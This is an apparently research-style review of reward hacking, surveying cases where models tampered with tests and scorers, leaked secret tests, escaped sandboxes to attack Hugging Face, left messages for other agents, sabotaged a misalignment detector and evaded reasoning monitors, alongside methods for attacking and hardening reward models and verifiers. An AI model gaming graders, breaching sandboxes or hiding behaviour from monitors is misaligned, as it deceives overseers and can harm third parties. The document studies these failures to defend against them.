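Large AI companies already train policies that can spend hours inside the system that scores them, and some of these policies have exploited it. Çağatan and Zhao point out that most known cases were discovered after the fact, in frontier systems where controlled study is impractical. None of the best-known cases has a matched pilot, meaning a smaller run with the same reward and tasks, so we have to judge whether a pilot would have revealed each exploit from how the exploit worked.

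### Exploits in production training

OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) described a frontier reasoning model that learned shortcuts for defeating the tests in its coding environments. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites that paper for one common remedy, patching the environment and the reward as new hacks appear.

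When developers patch an exploit during a training run, the run so far in effect becomes a pilot for the rest. If they have to keep patching, earlier training did not reveal every exploit the policy would later use. We can't tell from this whether the later exploits required more skill, more training time or only the removal of an easier exploit.

In an Anthropic study from the same year, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The model learned to cheat, so the environments had exploitable flaws. But because the researchers supplied the hints, we can't tell whether or when the model would have found those flaws unaided. As in the seeding experiments, a pilot without the hints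 might have shown no reward hacking. Golechha and colleagues later tried to reproduce the study with open models and got the mixed results described earlier.

The cheating also affected the model's behaviour on other tasks. The model feigned compliance with safety rules, and when the researchers asked it to help with the study's code, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in chat but not in programming, so a chat-only check would have missed the problem. Telling the model during training that hacking was allowed greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings increased it. Anthropic says it also tells Claude during training that hacking is allowed, as a backstop against reward hacks it fails to detect.

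According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude in August 2026 on the worst environments they could find. This model, called Hacker Opus, cheated and gamed benchmarks in dozens of examples. On tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it was no worse than the regular model. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the prompt said it would be graded and the environment contained a clearly visible grader.

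OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. It compares this to a classifier that appears to recognize a disease but has learned to identify the hospital that took the X-ray. A reward-seeking policy is hard to spot in a pilot run because it behaves like an honest one wherever the grader rewards only honest work. The two policies may be indistinguishable if the pilot uses the developer's best-built environments.

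Qi and colleagues used only bad environments, so they could find out what models learn from such environments without waiting for a normal run to reach them. Their experiment is weaker evidence of how soon models would learn the same habits from a normal mix of mostly sound tasks. It also didn't compare models of different sizes.

### The same models before and after reinforcement learning

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. They tested four pairs of open-weight models for specification gaming, which they define as an unintended action that scores highly. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further training that included reinforcement learning.

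Their tests cover eight settings. Two of these consist of easy and hard programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, so a program can pass every test only by satisfying the faulty one. In the others, a model can game the specification by

- inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing;
- withholding a feedback link from angry customers;
- hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant;
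- recording invalid sales to reach a quota;
- choosing a wrong multiple-choice answer because the prompt says it will score well;
- choosing a misaligned action that promises a high reward.

In all four pairs, the model with reinforcement learning gamed its specifications more often, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The smallest increase came from the Olmo 3 pair, whose first model had already learned from answers written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, both trained with reinforcement learning. The next smallest was 56%, from DeepSeek V3 to R1. The average increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301%, to about four times the original rate, in the coding ones. All these models had trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers.

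If we treat the first model in each pair as a pilot run with zero training steps, it would have shown some gaming, but less than there was after training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues didn't test checkpoints in between, so we don't know whether the rate rose smoothly or jumped.

The data-entry setting shows one way a weak model can look safer than it is. The model works at a command line, reads several task files and saves its answers to a results file. One task file is empty. A script that the model can read checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. An honest model reports the missing task, while a gaming model makes up an answer. The models without reinforcement learning had more trouble getting far enough to do either.

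The measured hack rate is therefore a product:

hack rate = P(the model gets far enough) × P(it cheats, given that it gets far enough)

Suppose a weak model gets far enough to cheat in 10% of attempts and cheats in 60% of those, while a strong model gets far enough in 95% and cheats in 40% of those. The weak model's hack rate is 6% and the strong model's is 38%, although the weak model is more likely to cheat when it can. Reporting the two factors separately would help, but 100 attempts by the weak model would leave only about ten from which to estimate how often it cheats when it can.

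The models trained with reinforcement learning also wrote more often about facts that make gaming possible, for example that the script would accept an answer to a task the model had never seen. The researchers couldn't tell whether these models considered such facts more often or just put them into words more often.

The amount of reasoning had a weaker effect. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers compared limits of 2,480 and 16,000 tokens, and for the others they used the developers' low and high reasoning levels. All six models gamed more overall at the high level, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with any amount of it. A pilot that limits reasoning to save money could therefore underestimate or overestimate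 gaming.

These results come from finished models on unfamiliar tasks, so they don't measure how often each model exploited its own training reward. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the models had carried over exploits from training or had learned to reason in a more goal-directed way. They chose some exploits that take little skill so they could measure weaker models too. Capability may have a larger effect on exploits that are hard to carry out.

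### Tests that weaker agents did not break

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the model-evaluation organization METR, reports that METR had tried its test tasks on people and on language-model agents, partly to make the tasks robust to cheating. The newest models still modified tests and scoring code or got hold of existing solutions. METR was building an evaluation, not a training reward, but developers rely on the same kind of inference when they take a clean pilot as evidence that later models won't hack a reward.

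According to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*, METR found reward hacks in 1% to 2% of OpenAI o3's attempts. In one, the model overwrote the functions that timed its program so that they returned artificially short times. If earlier agents had hacked as often as o3, about 300 independent attempts would probably have exposed the weaknesses o3 exploited, by the rule of three.

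By June 2026, cheating had made one model's ability hard to measure at all. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. The estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts:

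| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures may understate what the model could do, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

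All three methods would give the same answer for a model that never cheated. An evaluator who had tested only such models could have plotted a smooth trend with any of the three, and would have had no reason to think the choice of method mattered. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. A developer who forecasts pass rates from small models can run into the same problem.

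How much cheating an evaluator finds also depends on how closely they look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks, under three prompts. With the basic prompt, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions, so only 26.1% of attempts solved the task honestly. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs or 3.4% of successful ones. The audits used different denominators and models, so they don't directly contradict one another, but anyone relying on the earlier figures would have expected very little cheating.

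Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat, and in the strictest version listed the forbidden behaviours. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the infrastructure that ran the test. A pilot that shows a drop in one known exploit may therefore miss a rise in another.

### The Hugging Face incident

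In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Early accounts said the agents were after the benchmark's answers. In August, METR investigated and concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked. On either account, the agents were trying to raise their score by means other than doing the task.

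The attack followed about two months of related behaviour. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* summarizes a talk by two OpenAI researchers, who traced the behaviour to a training task that a model couldn't complete because its environment blocked files it needed. The model probed the restrictions and found a way to leave messages that other agents could read. Agents later got onto the internet and shared how they had done it. OpenAI noticed only when a server crashed in early July. It fixed the flaws and resumed training but overlooked the messages, and the agents broke through the restrictions again within days.

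The original trigger, an impossible task, doesn't depend on the size of the run, and a review of the tasks might have caught it without any training. The later steps would be harder to reproduce in a smaller run because they took many agents working at once and considerable hacking skill, which a small model would probably lack.

The number of agents matters because a discovery by one can spread to the rest. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. With 1,000 agents, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and if they can exchange messages, the others can copy the method. In a pilot with ten isolated agents, the chance is only about 1%, and the other agents would not learn of the discovery. Shared messages also break the independence assumption behind the earlier bounds.

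For more than a month, OpenAI's training record showed no exploits only because nobody had detected them. A pilot run with the same monitoring could have looked clean for the same reason.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations after a misconfiguration had given them internet access. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the public versions may behave differently. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had audited the finished models, so the same audits of a smaller pilot would probably not have given that warning either. Anthropic has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise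 with no permitted solution. Both companies paused some work and changed their rules after the incidents.

### Low hack rates in highly capable models

All this could suggest that hacking simply grows with capability. A comparison from late 2026 contradicts that. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by an AI security company, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Fakti.bg gives further results from the same tracker, which complete this selection:

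| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The definition of reward hacking includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. For instance, one agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. A model could therefore score badly through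 carelessness, without tampering with any test files.

GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate isn't due to a lack of ability, since OpenAI calls it and Sol its most capable released models for cybersecurity. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's lighter Flash line, has the highest rate. Anyone who had used it as a pilot for a stronger model would more likely have got a false alarm than false reassurance.

We don't know what caused the differences, because the developers changed much more than capability. A developer can remove flawed environments, penalize cheating or train a model to report that a task is impossible, and any of these may matter more than size. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, which suggests that a company's training methods explain part of the gap. The ranking is therefore compatible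 with exploit rates rising with size when all else is equal.

A low rate may also overstate how well a model behaves outside tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. METR had warned months earlier that a large drop in visible misbehaviour could be a bad sign, because models might have learned to avoid detection. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops models from learning them in training but not from recognizing that they are being tested. We can't tell from the 0.8% figure how much of the improvement is real.

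The average can also hide a serious exploit. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%.

### Reports from users and developers

Everyday use provides a much larger sample, but it is poorly recorded. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection doesn't count sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. Still, it suggests that some exploits get past all the checks developers make before release.

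Many users never see such behaviour. Astral Codex Ten describes a theory from the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable in everyday work and has noticed irritating habits but no elaborate deception. In this theory, quick habits carry over from training to ordinary use, while plans that take many steps to form, such as the Hugging Face attack, appear only in graded tasks. If the theory is right, a short pilot could reveal the habits but would rarely last long enough for the plans to form. The evidence for the theory so far is one person's experience and the behaviour of Hacker Opus.

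Public knowledge of training depends largely on the developers. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its post about the evaluation. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but also that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR still credits OpenAI with sharing internal incidents. Such disclosures can make a company that monitors closely and reports openly look worse than one that does neither.

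Selective disclosure also distorts the public record of pilot runs. If a pilot exposes an exploit, the developer can fix the reward before the full run, and there may be no incident to report. A missed exploit may lead to an attack on another company's servers. Public cases are therefore likely to overrepresent pilots that missed exploits, and can't be used to estimate what share of flawed rewards small runs catch.

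## Stress tests: attacking a reward with a stronger optimizer than the policy

Before the full run, developers can search for exploits with an optimizer stronger than the pilot policy, fix what they find, and search again. This replaces the assumption that a strong policy won't find exploits a weak one missed with the assumption that the optimizer would find any exploit the full run's policy could find.

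### Drawing many answers from the same policy

The attack that takes the least compute is best-of-n sampling from the pilot policy. A person or a more reliable judge rates the answers that the proxy scores highest. If these ratings fall as n grows, the proxy overrates something that the policy already writes occasionally.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a numerical example with five possible answers. The proxy gives its highest score to an answer with a true reward of only 0.1, which the policy writes once in 200 attempts. The average true reward is 0.31 for a single draw. When the answer with the highest proxy score is selected from n draws, the average rises to about 0.68 at n = 8, where the answer with the highest true reward is selected more than half the time. It falls to about 0.10 at n = 1,000, where nearly every set of draws includes the overrated answer.

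Some reward models fail much sooner. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-n made the answers worse once n exceeded 16. The preference labels had 25% noise, about the level of disagreement in real annotations.

Searching further this way soon becomes expensive. By the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, the KL divergence from the starting policy is:

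| Number of answers, n | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10 |
| 8.9 million | 15 |
| 1.3 billion | 20 |

For large n, the second term is almost 1, so each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. Drawing 60,000 answers to each of 100 prompts takes 6 million answers, slightly more than a training run of 7,400 steps with 768 rollouts per step produces.

Reinforcement learning can go much further because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. A policy that moves 0.05 nats per token is 50 nats from its starting point over a 1,000-token answer. Best-of-n would need about 10²² samples to get that far. Gao and colleagues found that distances under the two methods aren't equivalent, but a best-of-n test that finds no hacking still leaves most of the range of a long training run untested.

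Best-of-n also helps little against a pass-or-fail test. All passing answers tie, so the method does not favor an exploit over a legitimate solution and amounts to ordinary sampling.

### Optimizing the text directly

An attacker with access to a reward model can also construct high-scoring text without using a policy to write it. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) does this with process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. The researchers add a string of tokens to solutions to competition maths problems. They represent each added token as a mixture of all possible tokens, adjust the mixtures to raise the score, and gradually force each mixture towards a single token.

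An attack that added 100 tokens raised the score given by the 1.5B Skywork model from 0.237 to 0.954. On the following year's problems, it raised the score from 0.305 to 0.924. The 7B Skywork model's score rose only from 0.287 to 0.352, and a 7B Qwen model's score fell from 0.658 to 0.437. *Reward Under Attack* treats the Qwen result as resistance, but a search for high scores that ends below its starting point may have failed, and another method might still find an exploit in the same model.

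A search can also work without access to the reward model's internals. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) trains an attack policy by reinforcement learning, using only the reward model's scores and no KL penalty. A fixed mapping replaces each token the policy writes with another token before scoring, so the search isn't confined to natural language. The policy learns to produce gibberish that gets extremely high scores.

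*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) instead keeps the text readable by building each answer token by token, balancing the reward model's score against how natural the text is, as measured by a language model. It looks for both bad answers with high scores and good answers with low scores. A policy can exploit only the first type of error, but the second also matters because it lowers the policy's reward for honest work.

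### Training an adversary

NVIDIA's Adv-RM, introduced by Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trains a language model specifically to find answers that a reward model overrates. Since nobody can compute the true reward cheaply, it uses a second reward model as a rough check. If R₁ is the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from the second model, the adversary earns

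R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T

R₁ − C otherwise

where T is the average R₁ of ordinary answers to the same prompt, and λ was typically about 10. The constant C makes the second case always worse than the first. The adversary therefore has to write something that the target rates above average and the second model rates as badly as possible. The researchers keep only answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.

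They attacked three leading reward models. For comparison, they trained an ordinary policy against each one for three times as long as gave the best performance. Human raters then judged whether the answer the reward model preferred was the worse of the two.

| Reward model | Success of the adversary | Success of the overtrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 24% |
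| Nemotron, 340B | 79% | 18% |

Skywork gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. The 70B model gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model gave them to answers without punctuation. The adversary started from an 8B model, so it was a stronger attacker because of its training objective, not its size.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its preference data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than an adversarial one, and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds of attack and repair, the adversary no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps, though their peak performance was only slightly higher. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have learned little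 about the flaw or its removal.

The second reward model is the weak point, because the adversary gets no reward for finding an answer that fools both models. Automated judges can miss the same flaws. For attacks on the 70B reward model, a 405B Llama model judged only 24% successful, compared with 83% for the human raters.

Later work uses the adversary's output to defend against reward hacking. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a hacker policy attacks a fixed reward model while a second model, the auditor, learns to recognize its exploits from the reward model's internal activity. During the real training run, the auditor reduces the reward for suspicious answers. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combines several kinds of attack when training the reward model. A language-model judge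 preferred the policies trained with this reward model, which also drifted less from their starting point.

### Asking a stronger model to break a test

Attacks on coding environments usually need no training, because a capable model can look for shortcuts when told to. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, but not the verifiers' source code. The models exploited 409 of the tasks, or 22%, in 3,632 separate attempts. A language model decided which passing attempts were exploits. When the researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks it had marked as exploited, they found no false positives.

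Many tasks had several flaws. One task required the agent to install a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The models passed with empty packages that had the right names, a dummy process, or a script that just printed the three resolutions. Blocking one of these exploits would have left the others open.

How hackable a benchmark looks depends on the attack. Zeng and colleagues found exploits in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) had reported exploits in only 13, apparently from the same attempts, so the two papers may have counted duplicate tasks differently. BenchJack, a tool from *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), passed nearly all 89 tasks by attacking the evaluation software that the tasks share.

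BenchJack uses a coding agent to find where the evaluator handles anything the tested agent can influence, check those places for eight known types of flaw, and write an exploit. It then runs the exploit through the benchmark's official scoring. Because the exploit does none of the tasks, a high score confirms that it works. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of them.

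After one round of patches, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked again, it found new ones, and the hack rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Two more rounds brought the hack rate below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them. In some of the other benchmarks, the agent and the evaluator ran in the same environment, which a patch to the code can't fix.

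Zhong and colleagues automated this cycle for individual tasks. A hacker model attacks the verifier, a fixer model patches it, and a solver model attempts the task honestly to check that the patch hasn't made it impossible. The hacker can read the verifier's code, which gives it an advantage over a policy in training. On KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, one hacker found a way to slow down the reference program that submissions must beat. The idea didn't depend on the source code, but 49 attempts without access to the code failed to find it.

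Zeng and colleagues extended the method and tested whether a weaker model could protect a verifier against stronger ones. They first moved each verifier into a separate sandbox that receives only the agent's output files. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then attacked and repaired 102 Terminal-Bench tasks for up to 15 rounds. These are the results when Claude Opus 5 attempted the tasks:

| Verifier | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks without hints | Attacks with a list of known exploits | Attacks with the verifier's code |
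|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The repairs blocked most attacks by a stronger model that couldn't see the code, but only about a third of its attacks when it could. Luna's own access to the code was essential. Without it, the final figure in the last column was 91.2%, barely better than with the sandbox alone.

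### Turning the policy against its own reward

A developer can also ask the policy to cheat. This requires no other model, and the policy has the same skills and tools it will start training with. Some models, such as the Qwen models in EleutherAI's experiments, find many exploits on request but seldom use them otherwise. If a policy behaves well in an ordinary pilot but finds an exploit when asked, the reward has a flaw that the policy could still learn to exploit during training.

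*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) prompts the model to hack whenever it can. The prompt presents the training run partly as a test of its environments and describes hacking as helpful in this case. Without such a reason, a model with safety training might refuse or hold back.

Fine-tuning the policy on examples of exploits can make it a more persistent attacker. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) released 3,632 exploit attempts from 331 environments that could serve as examples. The developer should fine-tune a copy of the policy and discard it afterwards, since hacking learned on one task can carry over to others, as it did from Countdown-Code to ordinary programming problems. The copy's results also have to stay separate from the pilot's, because seeding a policy with exploits changes how soon it starts using one.

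This attacker is no more skilled than the policy. It reveals exploits that the policy could already carry out but doesn't, and it can miss those that become possible only after more training.

### When surviving a stronger attacker is not enough

If the attacker could produce every behaviour open to the policy and always found the worst one, its failure to exploit the reward would prove the reward safe for that policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* proves that adding policies to a set can't reduce the largest amount by which a proxy overestimates the true reward. But a search of the larger set may still fail to find that maximum.

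An attacker that can move further from the starting policy can't necessarily reach everything the policy can. The same paper gives an example with three worthless answers, where the proxy rewards only the second. The starting policy gives each answer a third of the time. An attacker that moves 0.28 nats away, but only towards the first answer, never raises the proxy reward above its starting value of 0.33. A policy that moves 0.013 nats towards the second answer raises it to 0.40.

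In Adv-RM, the adversary and the overtrained policies found different flaws. The adversary found gibberish and missing punctuation, while the policies mostly wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. An adversary that looks for the worst answers with high scores can miss a mild flaw that ordinary training would gradually make worse.

An attacker told to cheat also looks for deliberate tricks, so it can miss exploits that a policy stumbles on by accident and training then reinforces. Many of the early exploits in EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment looked accidental.

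Giving an attacker more information can make it less effective. After Zeng and colleagues moved the verifiers into a sandbox, Opus 5 succeeded less often with a list of known exploits than without one, probably because it used its attempts on methods that no longer worked.

Training can make the parts of an exploit common one at a time, while best-of-n has to sample the whole exploit at once. If an exploit consists of five choices with a 1% chance each, best-of-n would need about 30 billion samples to have a 95% chance of finding it. If each choice slightly raises the proxy on its own, training needs only about 300 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing a given choice, and the next updates can reinforce it. Training doesn't have this advantage if only the complete sequence raises the proxy.

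*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes than methods that don't change a model's weights. The largest reported difference, a factor of 25, came from a single example about social-media engagement and may not apply elsewhere.

Attackers can imitate some of this by attacking again after each repair. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to fix a bug in an astronomy library. Zeng and colleagues compared a verifier they had repaired once, after collecting a batch of attacks, with one they had repaired over repeated rounds of attacks. Opus 5, with access to the code, defeated the first verifier in all three attempts and the second in none. Over all 102 tasks, its success rate was 83.3% after the single repair and 63.1% after the repeated ones, with the same checks on honest solutions.

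A policy may be weaker than the attacker when training starts and stronger when it ends. A company training the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to test with even at the start, so the attacker's advantage has to come from more information or more attempts. The experiment with Luna is the best evidence that this can partly work, but Opus 5 still got past many of the repairs.

A success rate of zero can also be misleading if the attacker couldn't read the verifier's code. After the repairs to 53 KernelBench tasks, Opus 5 never succeeded without the code, with or without a list of known exploits. With the code, it succeeded in 81.1% of attempts and on 47 of the 53 tasks. A policy in training usually can't read the code either, but it makes far more attempts than an evaluator does and gradually learns from its rewards what the verifier accepts.

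Each task also received few attacks. Before the repairs, Opus 5 exploited 295 tasks across the three benchmarks without hints. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. By the same arithmetic as for clean pilots, three failures on a task are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. Together, the results on the 201 tasks show that attacks became much less successful, but not that any one of those verifiers is safe.

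The choice of tasks also makes the results look better than they might be in training. The loop accepts a repair only if the weaker model solves the task honestly, so it can't repair tasks that this model can't solve. On those tasks, an exploit would face the least competition from honest solutions.

Direct comparisons between stress tests and later training are rare. Zeng and colleagues left the effect of their repairs on reinforcement learning to future work. Zhong and colleagues tested theirs against published KernelBench exploits, some of which came from agents trained by reinforcement learning. The repairs cut the exploits' success rate from 62% to 0%, so they covered exploits that training had already produced elsewhere. The researchers measured this on a single task, though it used the same verifier as the others. For learned reward models, policies improved for longer with Adv-RM,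 which suggests that its attacks overlap with what ordinary policies exploit. The improvement lasted two or three times as long, so policies may still have found other flaws later.

A stress test can also go out of date when the reward changes. Adv-RM's attacks on one reward model transferred weakly at best to the others, so a developer who replaces or retrains a reward model can't assume that the old attacks will expose the new one's flaws.

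Developers can keep using a stronger check during the run. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) notes that such a check is often available but too expensive to apply to every rollout. In its experiments, a limited number of checks suppressed hacking best when applied to the prompts with the lowest pass rates. Targeting helped only when the exploits caught were penalized. When their reward was merely cancelled, targeted checks worked no better than random ones.

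### Exploits that training would never reach

A stress test can reject a reward that would have worked, most clearly when the exploit it finds is gibberish. If the starting policy gives each token in a 100-token string a probability of about 1 in 100,000, the whole string has a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰. A policy trained to write that string in half its answers would have a KL divergence of about 575 nats from the starting policy, which a KL penalty of any normal strength would prevent.

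A policy would also have to find the string during training. In *Reward Under Attack*, random tokens earned low scores, so most partial attempts would earn nothing that training could reinforce. But the scores formed a wide peak around the successful strings, so a policy that somehow got near one could climb towards it. Short nonsense is easier to find, since a policy may already write it occasionally, as with the lone brackets that some judges accept.

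Developers can estimate whether an exploit matters by computing its probability under the starting policy, or by adding it to a copy of the policy and checking whether it survives training. An attack will also produce fewer irrelevant exploits if it keeps its text natural or starts from the same model as the policy. But these restrictions make the attacker more like the policy, and so more likely to miss the same exploits.

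An exploit can be worth repairing even if a policy is unlikely to find it. A policy might never write an answer without punctuation unprompted, and no ordinary user would want one, but the high score shows that the reward model isn't responding properly to an obvious defect. Training on such examples also made the reward models in the Adv-RM experiments harder to exploit in ordinary use.

### What attacks and repairs cost

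In the Adv-RM experiments, training a reward model and a policy in the usual way took 224 GPU-hours, and two rounds of attack and repair brought the total to 672. Testing a verifier with a language model is much cheaper. Zeng and colleagues spent an average of $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task, $1.65 per automatically generated command-line task, and $4.42 per KernelBench task. At those prices, testing 10,000 training tasks would cost between about $14,500 and $44,200. The full cost would be higher because these figures exclude some of the judging and all of the preparation.

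Repairs can also make a reward reject more honest work. When Zeng and colleagues removed all the checks on their fixer, Opus 5's success rate in honest attempts fell from 93.1% to 71.2%. The verifiers were slightly harder to attack without the checks, but partly because they rejected more attempts of every kind. Even with the checks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate in honest attempts at the automatically generated tasks fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

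Testing a repaired verifier on old solutions isn't enough to catch repairs that block legitimate new ones. In one task, a repaired verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new one because the repair had blocked a file that the new program needed. Zhong and colleagues had a similar problem on KernelBench, where they checked patches only against a reference solution. The fixer blocked a legitimate way of compiling code because the reference didn't use it.

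Adversarial training also repairs a reward model only up to a point. In the Adv-RM experiments, about 1,000 adversarial examples produced the best policies, and adding more made the policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, stronger adversarial training made the reward model less accurate on ordinary data than a model with no adversarial training, and the judge showed no significant preference for the resulting policies over those from medium-strength training.

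A careless search for defects also often leads to mistaken repairs. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares ways of finding faults in synthetic websites built for training agents. Fixed rules were usually right when they reported a defect but missed many. A single check by a language model found more defects but led to more unnecessary repairs. The researchers tested their own combined method with an audit that had played no part in the repairs. The method wrongly marked 2.3% of tasks as possible, compared with 12.4% for the unrepaired websites.

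Such mistakes matter more in training than in a benchmark. If a repair makes the verifier reject honest solutions, the policy gets less reward for doing the task properly, and Prime Intellect's experiments suggest it will adopt any remaining exploit sooner.

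## Forecasts: predicting from small runs when larger ones will exploit a reward

Attacks and repairs are unlikely to remove every loophole, so a developer also wants to forecast how large a model has to be before it exploits one. Suppose models with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters have trained on a reward, and each then produces 1,000 rollouts without an exploit. By the rule of three, each model's exploit rate is below about 0.3%.

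To extend these results to larger models, we need to assume a curve. A common choice for a rate p that climbs from near 0 to near 1 is the logistic curve, on which the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by a fixed amount each time the model doubles in size. A rate of 0.3% has log-odds of about −5.8, and a rate of one half has log-odds of 0. If the 4B model's true rate is 0.3% and the log-odds rise by 2 per doubling, the rate reaches one half after 2.9 doublings, at about 30B. The answer changes a lot with the slope and with the starting rate:

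| True rate at 4B | Log-odds rise by 2 per doubling | Rise by 1 | Rise by 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 30B | 220B | Never |
| 0.01% | 97B | 2,400B | Never |

The clean results rule out a constant rate of 0.3%, which would have produced about 12 exploits in the 4,000 rollouts. If the curve is flat, it has to lie below about 0.075%. But we can't tell from these results which slope is right. If the 4B model's rate is 0.01%, the chance that all 4,000 rollouts are clean is 89% with a slope of 2, 86% with a slope of 1 and 67% with a slope of 0.

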